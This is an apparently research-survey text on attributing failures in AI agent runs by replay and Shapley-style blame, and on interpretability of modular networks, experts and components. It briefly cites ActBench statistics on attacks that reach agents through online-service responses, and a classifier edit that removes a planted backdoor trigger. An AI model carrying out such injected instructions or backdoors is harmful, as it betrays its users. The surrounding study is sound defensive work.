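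Natural failures seem to contain fewer such clues. Xu and Gao used a second benchmark, AFTraj, to compare a classifier based on the words of each step with one based only on features such as the step's position and length. The word-based classifier was more accurate on injected errors (64% against 45%) but not on natural failures (58% against 63%).

Training on artificial failures can still be useful. *AgenTracer* (2025) trained a small model on replayed runs and injected faults, then tested it on Who&When, whose failures arose naturally. The small model beat the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 by up to 18%. Clues left by the injection procedure cannot explain that result, because the test runs had no injected faults.

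### Replaying the run with one action changed

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, do without labels altogether. They give a failed run to a diagnosing model and test whether its advice works:

1. The diagnosing model receives the task, the list of tools and the complete log, and learns that the run failed but not why. It names one step t and one replacement action a′.
2. The test program restores the environment to its state just before step t. It does so by repeating every earlier action from the start and checking that each result matches the recording byte for byte.
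3. The program carries out a′ in place of the original action. The original agent sees the result and continues alone until it finishes, and a checker compares the final state with the correct one. The program does this five times, because the agent's choices vary.
4. The program restores the same state again, repeats the agent's original action, and lets the agent continue another five times. These placebo runs measure how often a fresh attempt from that point would have succeeded anyway.
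5. The score is the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate of the placebo.

In symbols,

ρ̂(t, a′) = (1/k) · Σ_{j=1…k} Y_j(t, a′) − (1/k) · Σ_{j=1…k} Y_j(t, a_t)

where a_t is the original action, k = 5, and Y_j is 1 if continuation j succeeds and 0 if it fails. Canale and Soulis call this score causal repair. The diagnosing model can't coach the agent, because the program discards or shortens any free text in the replacement action.

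In one run, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. It issued the refunds, but its email to the customer was missing or incomplete according to the checker. Seven diagnosing models rewrote the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in all five continuations. With the original email it succeeded in one of five, so these diagnoses scored

5/5 − 1/5 = 0.8, or +80 points

Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, changed the amount of a refund at step 42. The agent failed all five runs with this change but succeeded in three of the five placebo runs, so the score was 0/5 − 3/5, or −60 points. Without the placebo runs, the change would have scored zero, which would not have shown that it made the agent fail more often.

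### Results for thirteen models

The runs took place in OpsWorld, a simulated back office for an online shop. Each failure involved a single agent, though the procedure would apply to any team whose full state a program can restore. Canale and Soulis kept a failure only if the agent failed at least two of three new attempts at the same task, and if replaying its own action at an early point led to success at most one time in five. This left 62 failures, averaging 66 steps. All came from small, fast models, including 41 from one model.

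The last column of the table gives the share of failures for which a model chose the step that the other models chose most often.

| Diagnosing model | Causal repair (points) | 95% interval | Chose the consensus step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | +51.3 | 40 to 63 | 79% |
| Kimi K3 | +48.4 | 38 to 59 | 74% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +48.4 | 37 to 60 | 74% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | 35 to 59 | 65% |
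| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | 35 to 55 | 84% |
| GLM 5.3 | +45.2 | 36 to 55 | 76% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +42.9 | 33 to 53 | 77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | +42.9 | 32 to 54 | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +42.3 | 31 to 53 | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +38.4 | 28 to 48 | 56% |
| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | 26 to 47 | 66% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | +36.1 | 26 to 47 | 66% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | 22 to 43 | 68% |

The ranking of the models is unreliable. None of the 78 pairs among the thirteen models differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. When Canale and Soulis randomly split the failures into halves and ranked the models on each, the two rankings had an average correlation of only 0.47. They estimate that reliably detecting a 10-point difference between two of the leading models would take about 84 failures.

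The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting, because at that setting they used up their output allowance. With a larger allowance and the highest setting, Claude Haiku 5.5 rose from +32.3 to +47.4, which would have moved it from last place to fourth.

Even a single model's diagnosis can change between attempts. GPT-6 Luna diagnosed all 62 failures twice and chose the same step 74% of the time. Its average score changed by only 3.5 points, but its score on an individual failure changed by 21 points on average. A developer with one failed run to explain would benefit from asking more than once and replaying the answers.

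The consensus column shows that the ranking depends on the scoring method. If agreement with the other models had been the label, GPT-6 Astra would have come first instead of joint seventh. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between agreement and causal repair was 0.43.

The placebo correction lowered the models' success rates by only 2 to 12 points. Restarting from a random step with no change succeeded 27.7% of the time, but the models mostly chose steps from which the agent seldom recovered by itself.

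Canale and Soulis also tested the last-step shortcut by forcing GPT-6.1 Sol to choose the last step of every run, while leaving it free to choose the replacement action. Its score fell by 17.1 points (95% interval 6 to 28), from +45.2 to +28.1. This test is gentler than Naagarajan and Streif's rule, since the model still read the whole run before choosing an action. The score also stayed well above zero, and some failures are in fact due to one missing action at the end. In the 117 diagnoses where the models chose the last step without being forced to, the repair worked 90% of the time.

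### An effective repair may not address the cause

Replay shows where a change would have helped, which may not be where the problem began. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips reading the company's refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making the agent read the policy or correcting the amount at step 40 could each fix the run, and both repairs can receive the full score. Either is enough for someone who only wants the refund to be right, but a developer who wants to prevent the next failure needs to know that the agent skipped the policy, because correcting the amount wouldn't stop it from doing so again.

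A low score can also mislead. The method allows only one replacement action, so a diagnosis could correctly identify one of several independent mistakes and still score zero because the others would remain. In 13 of the 62 failures, the final state was wrong in three or more ways, and the average repair across the models was 13.4 points. In 12 others, the only faults were a missing refund and a missing or incomplete email, and the average was 73.5 points. Five failures were not repaired by any model.

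The original agent must also use the repair. If the new action opens a document, the agent must then read it correctly and act on it. The score therefore depends partly on the agent's abilities, and the same diagnosis might succeed with a stronger agent.

### When a restored run differs from the original

A replay can explain a failure only if the restored state matches the one in which the failure happened. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) would require such a replay before anyone publishes a claim that something in an agent's history caused its failure. Researchers would restore a point in the run, change only that part of the history, and let the agent continue. Pakhomov and Nijkamp would also accept an estimate from a method already checked against such experiments.

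They first argue that finished logs may not show why an agent failed. In ActBench, a collection of attacks on agents, 84.9% of the successful attacks in the tasks they could classify reached the agent through a response from an online service, but 84.6% of those tasks delivered the attack that way. After adjustment for the type of attack and the behaviour it aimed at, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02. The data therefore could not show whether the high share came from agents trusting such responses too much or from the test builders' choice of delivery method.

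Changing the history directly can separate such explanations. Pakhomov and Nijkamp list four kinds of change:

- repairing an earlier error
- presenting the same words as coming from a different source
- substituting neutral text of the same length
- inserting an error where there was none

They cite an experiment of the second kind, in which models corrected an identical false claim 23 to 93 points more often when it seemed to come from a user, a tool or a memory store than when it seemed to come from their own reasoning. In a team, the verifier's chance of catching an error may therefore depend on whose error it appears to be.

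Their second argument is that replays can go wrong without anyone noticing. They saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random, either 5% or 20% of the time. A fixed script chose the actions, so no language model added randomness. They restored several copies of each state and compared them with the live run that had continued from it. The copies agreed with one another in all 24 states, but they differed from the live run in 9 states at the 5% failure rate and 20 at the 20% rate.

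The snapshots had left out only the live run's position in the single long sequence from which the program drew its random numbers. Every copy therefore started from the same wrong position, so the copies all had the same tool failures, which differed from those in the live run. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored the position, all 24 states matched. Comparing the copies only with each other, a natural way to test a snapshot, would not have revealed the fault.

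They therefore ask researchers to publish a replay certificate, which is the measured rate at which restored runs agree with the original when nothing has been edited. They found several earlier methods that intervene and rerun, but no reported rate for any of them. Exact agreement may be impossible for agents that run on a company's servers. Researchers would then have to show that restored and original runs succeed about equally often, or match on some other measure chosen in advance.

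It is unknown how much these divergences matter for finding the cause of a failure. In the experiment, the script retried failed tools and always reached the same final result, so a test of outcomes alone would have missed the divergences. ReplayRCA is partly protected because its tools involve no chance and it rebuilds each state by repeating the earlier actions. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp tried this method with a fixed random sequence, it matched the live run in all 24 states. ReplayRCA's replacement and placebo runs also start from the same restored state, so comparing them would remain fair even if that state were slightly wrong, though the result might then describe a slightly different run from the one that failed.

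### Dividing the responsibility

Naming a single step is awkward when the failure required two mistakes. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) divides responsibility among steps. It keeps the recorded actions before a given step, lets the agent choose again at that step with the same information, continues to the end, and repeats this many times. If failure becomes much rarer, the choice at that step probably mattered.

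When the agent chooses again at step 3, it also chooses again at every later step, so an irrelevant early step will appear to matter if the crucial decision comes after it. Shah therefore selects the latest step at which a new choice still makes a statistically clear difference. Shah calls this step the point of commitment, because choosing again after it can no longer save the run. In the example of the invented fact, it would normally be the verifier's step.

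Shah tested the method on artificial models with known answers. In one of them, the run fails only if two particular steps both go wrong, while a third step has no effect. If each of the two steps goes wrong with probability q when the agent chooses again, the published total effect of 1 − q² = 0.91 implies that q = 0.3. Starting again from the first step means that the second is chosen again too, so the run fails with probability 0.3² = 0.09 and the effect is 1 − 0.09 = 0.91. Starting again from the second step leaves the first mistake in place, so the run fails with probability 0.3 and the effect is 0.70. The two effects add up to 1.61, so much of the responsibility is counted twice.

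The Shapley value avoids the double counting. Here v(S) is the probability of failure when the steps in S keep their recorded actions and the agent chooses again at all the others. This gives v(∅) = 0.09, v(1) = v(2) = 0.3 and v(12) = 1, so the share of the first step is

φ_1 = ½ · [(0.3 − 0.09) + (1 − 0.3)] = 0.455

The second step has the same share, and the two shares add up to 0.91. Shah's sampling procedure came close, estimating 0.44 for the first step, 0.45 for the second and about 0 for the third. These checks used only artificial models, so they do not establish how accurate the shares would be for real agents, whose runs are much longer.

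The same formula can divide responsibility among agents if all of one agent's steps count as a single player. In the example of the invented fact, the first agent and the verifier would each get half the blame if they were equally likely to do better on a second try. As with the pair of redundant components, equal shares do not show how the agents were organised, because two agents who worked side by side, with no duty to check each other, could get the same result.

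This matters when developers use the shares to decide which agent to keep or improve. Suppose a researcher agent sends notes to a messenger agent, which forwards them unchanged to a writer agent. The team needs all three agents to produce a report, so v is 1 for the full team and 0 for every smaller group. Each agent gets a third of the credit, and the messenger looks as valuable as the writer. If the developers let the researcher send its notes straight to the writer, without changing any of the agents, the messenger's share drops to zero and the other two get half each.

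The Shapley value averages over every order in which the agents could join, including orders that this team could never follow. Restricting it to the real order does not help, because the researcher joins first and adds nothing, the messenger then adds nothing, and the writer gets all the credit for completing the report. To find out whether the team needs the messenger, a developer would have to change the connection itself and run the task again.

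## A visual question-answering network built from named modules

*Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) introduced the neural module network, a design for answering questions about pictures. Its parts have names such as "find" and "count", but training determines what each part does, so the name is only a guess about the part's function. The developers of an agent team, by contrast, give each agent instructions that match its job title.

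### From a question to a network

A program builds a different network for each question from a stock of reusable modules. Most modules pass on an attention map, which gives every position in the picture a number for how relevant it is. For the question "Is there a red shape above a circle?", the steps are:

1. A grammar parser reduces the question to a skeleton, is(red, above(circle)), and fixed rules turn this into the layout measure[is](combine[and](attend[red], re-attend[above](attend[circle]))).
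2. The two "attend" modules scan the picture. One produces a map with high values on red things, the other a map with high values on circles.
3. The module re-attend[above] shifts the high values in the circle map upwards.
4. The module combine[and] keeps the positions that are high in both maps.
5. The module measure[is] converts the remaining map into "yes" or "no".

"What colour is the truck?" has a different layout, classify[color](attend[truck]). Later versions of the design, such as the one in *Learning to Reason* (2017), use the names "find", "filter" and "count".

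All the modules train together on pictures, questions and correct answers. The training data doesn't mark where the circles are, and attend[circle] starts out no better suited to circles than to squares. Andreas and colleagues call the module labels "a notational convenience" and expect each module to specialise because it appears in many layouts.

The network was right 90.6% of the time on 244 yes/no questions about drawings of coloured shapes, compared with 65.3% for a conventional network and 63.0% for always giving the most common answer. It also scored 89.7% on six-module layouts after training only on smaller ones, which suggests that each module did a fairly consistent job across layouts.

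On photographs, the modules alone scored 42.7%, less than the 48.8% of a network given only the question. The full system reached 54.8% by averaging the modules' answer with the answer from a question-only network. The layout therefore explains only part of the system, since the question-only network can predict that a bear is brown without using any module.

### Correct answers from the wrong steps

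Andreas and colleagues judged the attention maps by looking at examples. In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (2020), Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues measured whether modules perform the operations they are named for. They used NLVR2, where the task is to decide whether a sentence about two photographs is true, and DROP, whose questions about text passages often require counting or comparing.

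In NLVR2, the sentence "All the dogs are black" has the layout

equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))

For a question about black dogs, the "find" module should locate every dog, and the "filter" module should keep the black ones. Each module assigns a probability to every box that an object detector draws around a possible object. For 536 examples, annotators drew the boxes that each module should have chosen. The researchers supplied the correct layouts so that parsing mistakes would not count against a module.

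They scored a module's choices by precision P, the share of chosen boxes that were right, and recall R, the share of right boxes that the module chose. Module faithfulness is the average over examples of

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The best possible score was 0.89, because the detector sometimes drew no suitable box.

| Network | Answers correct | Module faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| One network without modules | 71.7% | – |
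| "Count" can see image features | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| "Count" only adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| "Count" also learns to discount overlapping and unlikely boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, with each module's other words hidden | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| The same, with extra supervision instead of hidden words | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| The same, with both | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The most accurate modular network was also the least faithful. For one picture, its "find" module gave most boxes meaningless probabilities, yet its "count" module returned the correct number, three.

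Making "count" less expressive helped because a module that receives only probabilities cannot search the image itself. But adding the probabilities also has a flaw, since twenty boxes with a probability of 5% each add up to one object.

Hiding words helped because the language encoder mixes information from the whole sentence into each word. In a sentence about llamas eating, for example, find[llamas] selected none of the llamas, apparently because it was searching for llamas that were eating. The extra supervision consisted of correct boxes from another dataset, used to train "find" and "filter" beforehand.

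Even the best network reached about half the possible score, and its reliability varied by object. The average was 0.71 for find[dogs] but 0.05 for safety pins.

On DROP, a module is faithful if it puts high probability on the right words, and a lower faithfulness score is better. Supervising the modules that find numbers and dates improved the score from 11.2 to 6.5 and slightly improved the answers, so making modules more faithful does not always reduce accuracy. In a network trained without correct layouts, removing a module that could answer directly from the text improved the faithfulness score from 9.5 to 6.9 but lowered answer quality from 63.5 to 60.8.

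More faithful modules did not consistently help with unfamiliar questions. On NLVR2, the least faithful network tended to generalise best. But on DROP, where the researchers trained networks on questions about maximums and tested them on minimums, and did the same with "greater than" and "less than", supervising the modules raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3.

### Why correct answers leave the steps open

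Suppose a picture shows three dogs, two of them black, and the layout is count(filter[black](find[dogs])). The modules could divide the work in at least three ways:

| Division of work | "Find" returns | "Filter" returns | "Count" returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| As named | All three dogs | The two black dogs | 2 |
| "Find" also filters | The two black dogs | The same two dogs | 2 |
| "Count" searches the image | Unrelated boxes | Unrelated boxes | 2 |

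Training on the final answer penalises none of these, because all three give the right number. More generally, for any reversible function g,

h_2 ∘ h_1 = (h_2 ∘ g⁻¹) ∘ (g ∘ h_1)

so two modules can change what passes between them without changing the output, provided they are flexible enough to compute g and undo it.

Using the same module in many questions should reduce the number of ways the modules can divide the work. If another sentence requires counting all the dogs, a "find" module that returns only black ones will produce errors. But if the module's input carries information about the rest of the sentence, it can return black dogs for one sentence and all dogs for another. Hiding the other words from the module prevents this, and a simpler "count" module rules out the division in the last row of the table. Supervising the intermediate outputs directly penalises both unintended divisions.

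### Interfaces that a simulation can check

Engineers often know what should pass between components before training them. In *Explainable AI for engineering design*, Geyer, Singh and Chen (2021) modeled building energy use with separate learned components for parts of the building. The components exchange engineering quantities that a physics simulation also calculates, so every interface has a reference value.

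They measured agreement with the simulation as

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the simulated value, ŷ the component's output and ȳ the average simulated value. A perfect match gives 1. The components for the building's outer shell scored between 0.92 and 0.99, and those for its interior zones between 0.78 and 0.93. The component-based model also predicted better for designs whose structure differed from the training examples, with an R² of 0.94 against 0.71 for a single network.

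If a prediction is wrong, an engineer can look for the first component whose output differs from the simulation's. With "find", someone would have to annotate every picture to do this. But how each component turns its inputs into outputs is still opaque, and matching a simulation does not guarantee that a component will match a real building.

### Separate weights for the same function

Most networks have no named modules, though training might put different functions in different places. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, used weight masks to look for such places. They trained a network on a whole task, froze its weights, and then trained a mask on one subtask. The mask multiplies each weight by 1 or 0, so it can delete a weight but not adjust it. A penalty for keeping weights removes those that the subtask doesn't need. They could then invert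 the mask, deleting the weights it had kept, to see what the rest of the network could do.

One network learned to add or multiply two numbers according to an instruction. The masks for the two operations overlapped less in the hidden layers than near the input and output, so the network had partly separated the functions. When a simple feedforward network kept only its addition weights, it tended to add even when the instruction was to multiply.

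In another test, networks received four numbers and had to output a + b and c + d. A single adder could have computed both sums. When the researchers deleted the weights that a recurrent network used for a + b, its accuracy on that sum fell from 100% to 2%, but its accuracy on c + d stayed at 100%, so it had learned two separate adders. After the same deletion, a feedforward network still got 20% of the a + b sums right, well above the 1% expected by chance, so the remaining weights could still compute some of those sums.

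Sharing depended more on where the numbers entered and left the network than on which operation it performed. Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is hard to learn because the weights would have to carry different inputs to one place without changing how the numbers are represented. An investigator who finds an adder therefore can't assume that it handles more than one pair of inputs, and correcting a fault in it could leave the same fault elsewhere.

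Masks can also show which features different functions share. In an image classifier, deleting the weights needed only for airplanes made the network label airplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds.

### Reusable modules with overlapping parts

An image classifier has a separate output for each class, so it might be easy to divide. Pan and Rajan (2020), in *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules*, split each of 16 small classifiers of digits, letters, clothes and Japanese characters into one module per class. To make the module for the digit 5, they ran examples of 5 through the network and deleted connections to inactive neurons. The resulting module labelled every image a 5, so they restored connections that responded strongly to other digits and merged the other nine outputs into a single "not 5".

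Running all ten modules and choosing the most confident one reduced accuracy by an average of 0.01% compared with the original network. Two modules could also form a new classifier without retraining, and it was usually about as accurate as one trained from scratch. An exception was telling shirts from T-shirts, where the modules scored 52.4% and a newly trained network scored 84.7%.

But these modules overlapped. Pan and Rajan measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items two sets share by the number of distinct items in the two sets combined. The average ranged from 0.40 to 0.75. Another way of splitting the classifiers reduced it to 0.14 or less in 14 of the 16 networks, but the accuracy of those networks was then between 10% and 23% (guessing would give 10%). In the other two, the overlap stayed near 0.5 and accuracy was 84% and 96%. Recognising a 5 seems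 to require many of the connections used to recognise other digits.

Later work extended the idea to convolutional networks. *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules* (2021) reports that splitting a network slightly reduces its accuracy, and *Reusing Convolutional Neural Network Models through Modularization and Composition* (2023) uses a genetic algorithm or gradient-based optimisation to select the parts. Both show that modules can be useful to a programmer, but a module can be useful without having a function of its own.

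### Experts in language models

Many large language models contain components that look like specialists. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer has dozens of small networks called experts, and a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of them. The layer's output is

y = Σ_{i ∈ top-k} g_i(x) · E_i(x)

where E_i is an expert, g_i is the weight the router gives it, and the sum covers the k experts with the highest weights. Developers adopted the design to save computation, and they do not assign roles to the experts.

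In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue that experts nevertheless have narrow, describable tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. For each expert, a language model read the 20 passages in which the expert contributed most strongly and wrote a one-sentence label. Another model used the label to distinguish ten passages in which the expert was active from ten in which other experts were active. Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8. The researchers also wrote new sentences to fit the labels of 30 experts. The labelled expert was usually among the eight that contributed most to the expected word. The router did not select it in 80% of tests with sentences written for other experts.

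These tests show that an expert does what its label says, but it may do other things too. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) used a learned decomposition to break the activations of two models into fine-grained features. They found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose each expert, then grouped them by meaning. A specialist in one subject would have all 20 features in one group, and 20 random features would cover about 16.6 groups. The experts in the two models averaged 10.8 and 11.3 groups. One expert responded both to instructions in the programming language C and to herbs and spices.

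Lasy and colleagues wrote descriptions that covered many such features and tested them on ordinary text, where each expert was active in 15% of the passages. Their descriptions scored 0.49 and 0.60 on the two models, compared with 0.38 and 0.31 for Herbst and colleagues' method. The earlier scores above 0.8 came from an easier test. If a share q of the passages are positive, always answering "yes" scores

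F1 = 2q / (1 + q)

which is 0.67 when q is one half but only 0.26 when q is 15%. The earlier test also used passages with unusually strong activity, so a label could describe an expert's most prominent role and miss the rest.

Routing records can mislead in other ways. *The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that the most-used experts were largely the same across nine subject areas, with an average Jaccard index of about 0.87. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) points out that the router is a linear function, so tokens with similar activations must get similar scores. But tokens with very different activations can also be sent to the same experts, so knowing which experts handled a token is not enough to determine what it had in common with the other tokens sent there.

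Heavy use also doesn't show that an expert matters. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, ranked the active experts at individual tokens by four common statistics, including how often the router chose them, and ablated the highest- and lowest-ranked. In 60 tests across layers of three models, no statistic reliably predicted which ablation would do more harm. Many experts were redundant. In the layers tested among the first ten of one model, removing seven of the eight active experts barely changed the model's predictions on average.

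Some interventions confirm a label. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that strengthening or suppressing very simple experts changed a model's output in the way expected from their labels, though 73.5% of the experts did not fit any group.

Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, tested Command A+, a much larger model with 218 billion weights. Before removing any experts, they used routing records to choose six families of 16 experts, for Arabic, Chinese, Spanish, mathematics, code and general reasoning. A family counted as a module if removing it harmed its own subject more than removing random experts did, and harmed every other subject at most a third as much.

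Only the Arabic family clearly passed. Removing it raised the model's loss on Arabic text by 1.80 nats. This multiplied the model's perplexity (roughly the number of words it was choosing between) by e^1.80 ≈ 6. The largest effect on another language was 0.43 nats. The mathematics family seemed selective based on the probability the model assigned to correct solutions, but removing it also made the model's answers less accurate on general reasoning.

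The Spanish family looked like a clean module on one collection of texts, and an investigator who used only that collection would have reported it as one. On Wikipedia articles, removing the family raised the loss by 1.29 for Spanish and 0.43 for Arabic, almost exactly a third as much. The family passed the test for a module by 0.002 in a compressed version of the model and failed by 0.015 in the uncompressed one.

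## Predicting what happens when parts of an image classifier are removed

Salomone and colleagues had to remove each family of experts from Command A+ to find out what the model would lose. An image classifier with 22,720 filters has far too many possible groups of filters to test them all. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) therefore introduce COAR (component attribution via regression), a method that uses the effects of removing some groups to predict the effects of removing others.

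### From random removals to a score for each component

COAR explains the output for one picture at a time. For a classifier, the output is usually the margin: the network's raw score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. A positive margin means a correct answer. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a random subset of the components, such as 5% of the filters, and set their weights to zero.
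2. Run the ablated network on the picture and record the margin.
3. Repeat with new subsets, tens of thousands of times.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the margin from which components remained.

In symbols, let m_i be 1 if component i remains and 0 if it does not. The fitted model is

ŷ = b + Σ w_i · m_i

where the regression chooses b and the coefficients w_i to minimise the squared error over all the recorded runs. The coefficient w_i estimates how much the margin falls when component i goes, averaged over the random sets of other components that are missing at the same time. A negative coefficient means that the network would do better on this picture without the component. To predict the effect of removing a group, one adds up its members' coefficients.

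### A network with three components

Suppose a network's output is

y = m1 + 2·m2 + 3·m1·m3

Component 2 works alone, while component 3 is useful only when component 1 is present. The linear model has no term for the product m1·m3, so it has to share the 3 between two separate coefficients. If each component remains with probability p, independently of the others, the best linear approximation of the product is

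m1·m3 ≈ p·m1 + p·m3 − p²

With p = 1/2, the coefficients of the three components are therefore 2.5, 2 and 1.5, and the intercept is −0.75. With p = 0.9, the coefficients are 3.7, 2 and 2.7, and the intercept is −2.43. The table compares the predictions of both fits with the real output, and with the result of ablating components one at a time and adding up the effects. Component 2 is present in every case.

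| Removed | Real output | Fit with p = 1/2 | Fit with p = 0.9 | Adding single effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 5.25 | 5.97 | 6 |
| Component 1 | 2 | 2.75 | 2.27 | 2 |
| Component 3 | 3 | 3.75 | 3.27 | 3 |
| Components 1 and 3 | 2 | 1.25 | −0.43 | −1 |

Component 1's score depends on how many other components are removed, because component 1 matters more when component 3 is likely to be present. Scores fitted close to the intact network predict the effects of small removals well and of large removals poorly. You can't tell from any of the scores that components 1 and 3 work together, or from a high correlation between the predictions and the real outputs, which is 0.92 with p = 1/2.

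Adding a term for every pair of components would solve the problem here, but a network with 22,720 filters has about 258 million pairs.

### How accurate the predictions were

Shah and colleagues tested COAR on random subsets they had not used for fitting. They used three image classifiers and two language models, GPT-2 (2019) and Microsoft's Phi-2. The correlations are averages over many pictures or texts, for subsets the same size as those used in fitting.

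| Network and task | Components | Share ablated | Runs | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, small photographs in ten classes | 2,306 filters | 10% | 50,000 | 0.74 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 | 0.65 |
| ViT-B/16, the same photographs | 82,944 rows of weights | 5% | 200,000 | No figure in the text |
| GPT-2, next word in simple stories | 64,512 weight vectors | 2.5% | 200,000 | 0.85 |
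| Phi-2, yes/no questions about a passage | 55,552 blocks of ten weight vectors | 2.5% | 100,000 | 0.66 |

COAR beat four alternatives on all three image classifiers. One ablates each component alone and adds up the effects, and another approximates those effects from gradients. The other two, neuron conductance and internal influence, adapt Integrated Gradients to internal units. Ablating components one at a time was the best alternative on ResNet-50, with a correlation of 0.34.

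A correlation of 0.65 means the linear model accounts for about 42% (0.65²) of the variation in the margin, compared with 12% for the best alternative. Correlation does not measure errors in the overall level or scale of the predictions.

The method's accuracy declined slowly as the removals grew. On ResNet-18, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.68 when Shah and colleagues ablated 15% of the filters instead of 10%. On ResNet-50, scores fitted with 5% of the filters missing predicted the effects of small removals better than scores fitted with 10% missing, but were worse for large removals, as in the three-component example. Using a fifth of the runs lowered the correlation on ResNet-18 only slightly, from about 0.7 to 0.65.

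Removing random subsets is an easy test for a linear model, however. When 5% of the filters are removed, any given pair is removed together in only about one run in 400, so even a strong interaction between two filters would hardly affect the correlation. A group of filters chosen for a purpose may contain many pairs that interact strongly.

### Repairing a classifier by removing filters

Shah and colleagues also used the scores to choose groups. They wanted to change a network's behaviour on some target pictures, T, and leave it alone on reference pictures, R. For each component they calculated

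τ_i = (μ_i(T) − μ_i(R)) / √(σ_i²(T)/|T| + σ_i²(R)/|R|)

where μ_i and σ_i² are the mean and variance of the component's coefficients over a set of pictures. Ablating the components with the most negative τ should raise the margin on the targets, and ablating those with the most positive τ should lower it.

| Aim | Components ablated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct one picture of a pen labelled "keyboard" | 3 of 22,720 | Correct label, with the average margin unchanged |
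| Forget the class "chain-link fence" | 8 of 22,720 | Accuracy on that class fell from 66% to 20% |
| Recognise waterbirds photographed on land | 210 of 22,720 | Accuracy on the worst group rose from 64% to 83% |
| Recognise blond hair on men | 26 of 22,720 | Accuracy on the worst group rose from 47% to 85%, with a 5% drop overall |
| Ignore a planted blue square that means "airplane" | 25, about 1% | Accuracy on pictures with the square rose from 37% to 84% |
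| Ignore misleading words written on objects | 300 of 82,944 | Accuracy on real examples rose from 54% to 86% |

The edits needed few examples. Fifteen pairs of pictures with and without artificial text were enough to correct for the misleading words, and the correction also worked on real handwritten or printed words.

The researchers measured what each edited network did, so these results hold even if the linear model is wrong. They show that the scores can be used to find useful groups of filters among an enormous number of possible groups. They are much weaker evidence about what those filters compute. When the researchers looked at the pictures on which individual filters scored highest, the pictures for some filters had a clear theme, such as watch faces, but those for other filters had several unrelated themes.

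### Shapley values for components

The Shapley value also measures a component's effect while others are missing, but it covers every degree of removal. When each component remains with probability p, component 1 in the example has an average effect of 1 + 3p. Its Shapley value is the average of that effect over all p from 0 to 1:

φ_1 = ∫₀¹ (1 + 3p) dp = 2.5

The other two components get 2 and 1.5, and the three values add up to the intact network's output of 6. For an output with only pairwise interactions, these values always equal the coefficients at p = 1/2.

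Shapley values are therefore suitable for dividing up a network's whole performance. But the average used to compute them includes networks that have lost nearly all their filters and can no longer classify anything. COAR's runs stay closer to the working network, so its coefficients are more relevant to small edits.

Shapley values also take more computation to estimate. Removing all n components in one random order takes n runs, so the 200,000 runs that COAR used for ViT-B/16 would cover fewer than three orders. When computing their filter scores, Ghorbani and Zou stopped following an order once the network's performance had collapsed, and took further samples only for filters whose place in the top 100 was still uncertain. Each shortcut reduced the computation roughly tenfold.

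The scores were also useful for repairing networks. In a network that guessed gender from faces, removing the filters with the most negative scores raised accuracy on black women from 54.7% to 81.9%. In Inception-v3, removing 16 filters cut the success rate of an attack that used imperceptibly altered images from nearly 100% to 0.1%, though accuracy on normal images fell from 74% to 67%. An attacker who knew about the repair could still design a new attack.

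In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) extended a framework called Multiperturbation Shapley-value Analysis to outputs with many parts. They calculated a unit's contribution to each part and called the set of contributions a Shapley Mode. For a network that generates faces, they calculated how much each of 1,987 filters contributed to every pixel. They then grouped filters with similar contributions and removed whole groups. Removing one group changed a smile with visible teeth to one with closed lips. Removing the groups for both teeth and eyes made a dark shape appear around the eyes.

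They also scored the 256 experts of Mixtral 8x7B, a language model, on arithmetic, identifying languages and naming capital cities. Sampling 1,000 random orders took almost nine days on one high-end graphics processor. Removing one expert in the first layer lowered average accuracy by 16%, from 87.8%, while removing the other seven in that layer made no significant difference. On a separate set of school mathematics problems, removing the 70 experts that contributed least to arithmetic lowered accuracy by 14%, and removing the 40 that contributed most reduced it to zero.

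Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that such scores do not show how a unit works or whether two units are redundant. COAR's coefficients do not show this either.

### What replaces a removed component

Later layers still receive a value from an ablated component, so researchers have to choose that value. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the component's average output, and resample ablation uses its output on a different, randomly chosen input.

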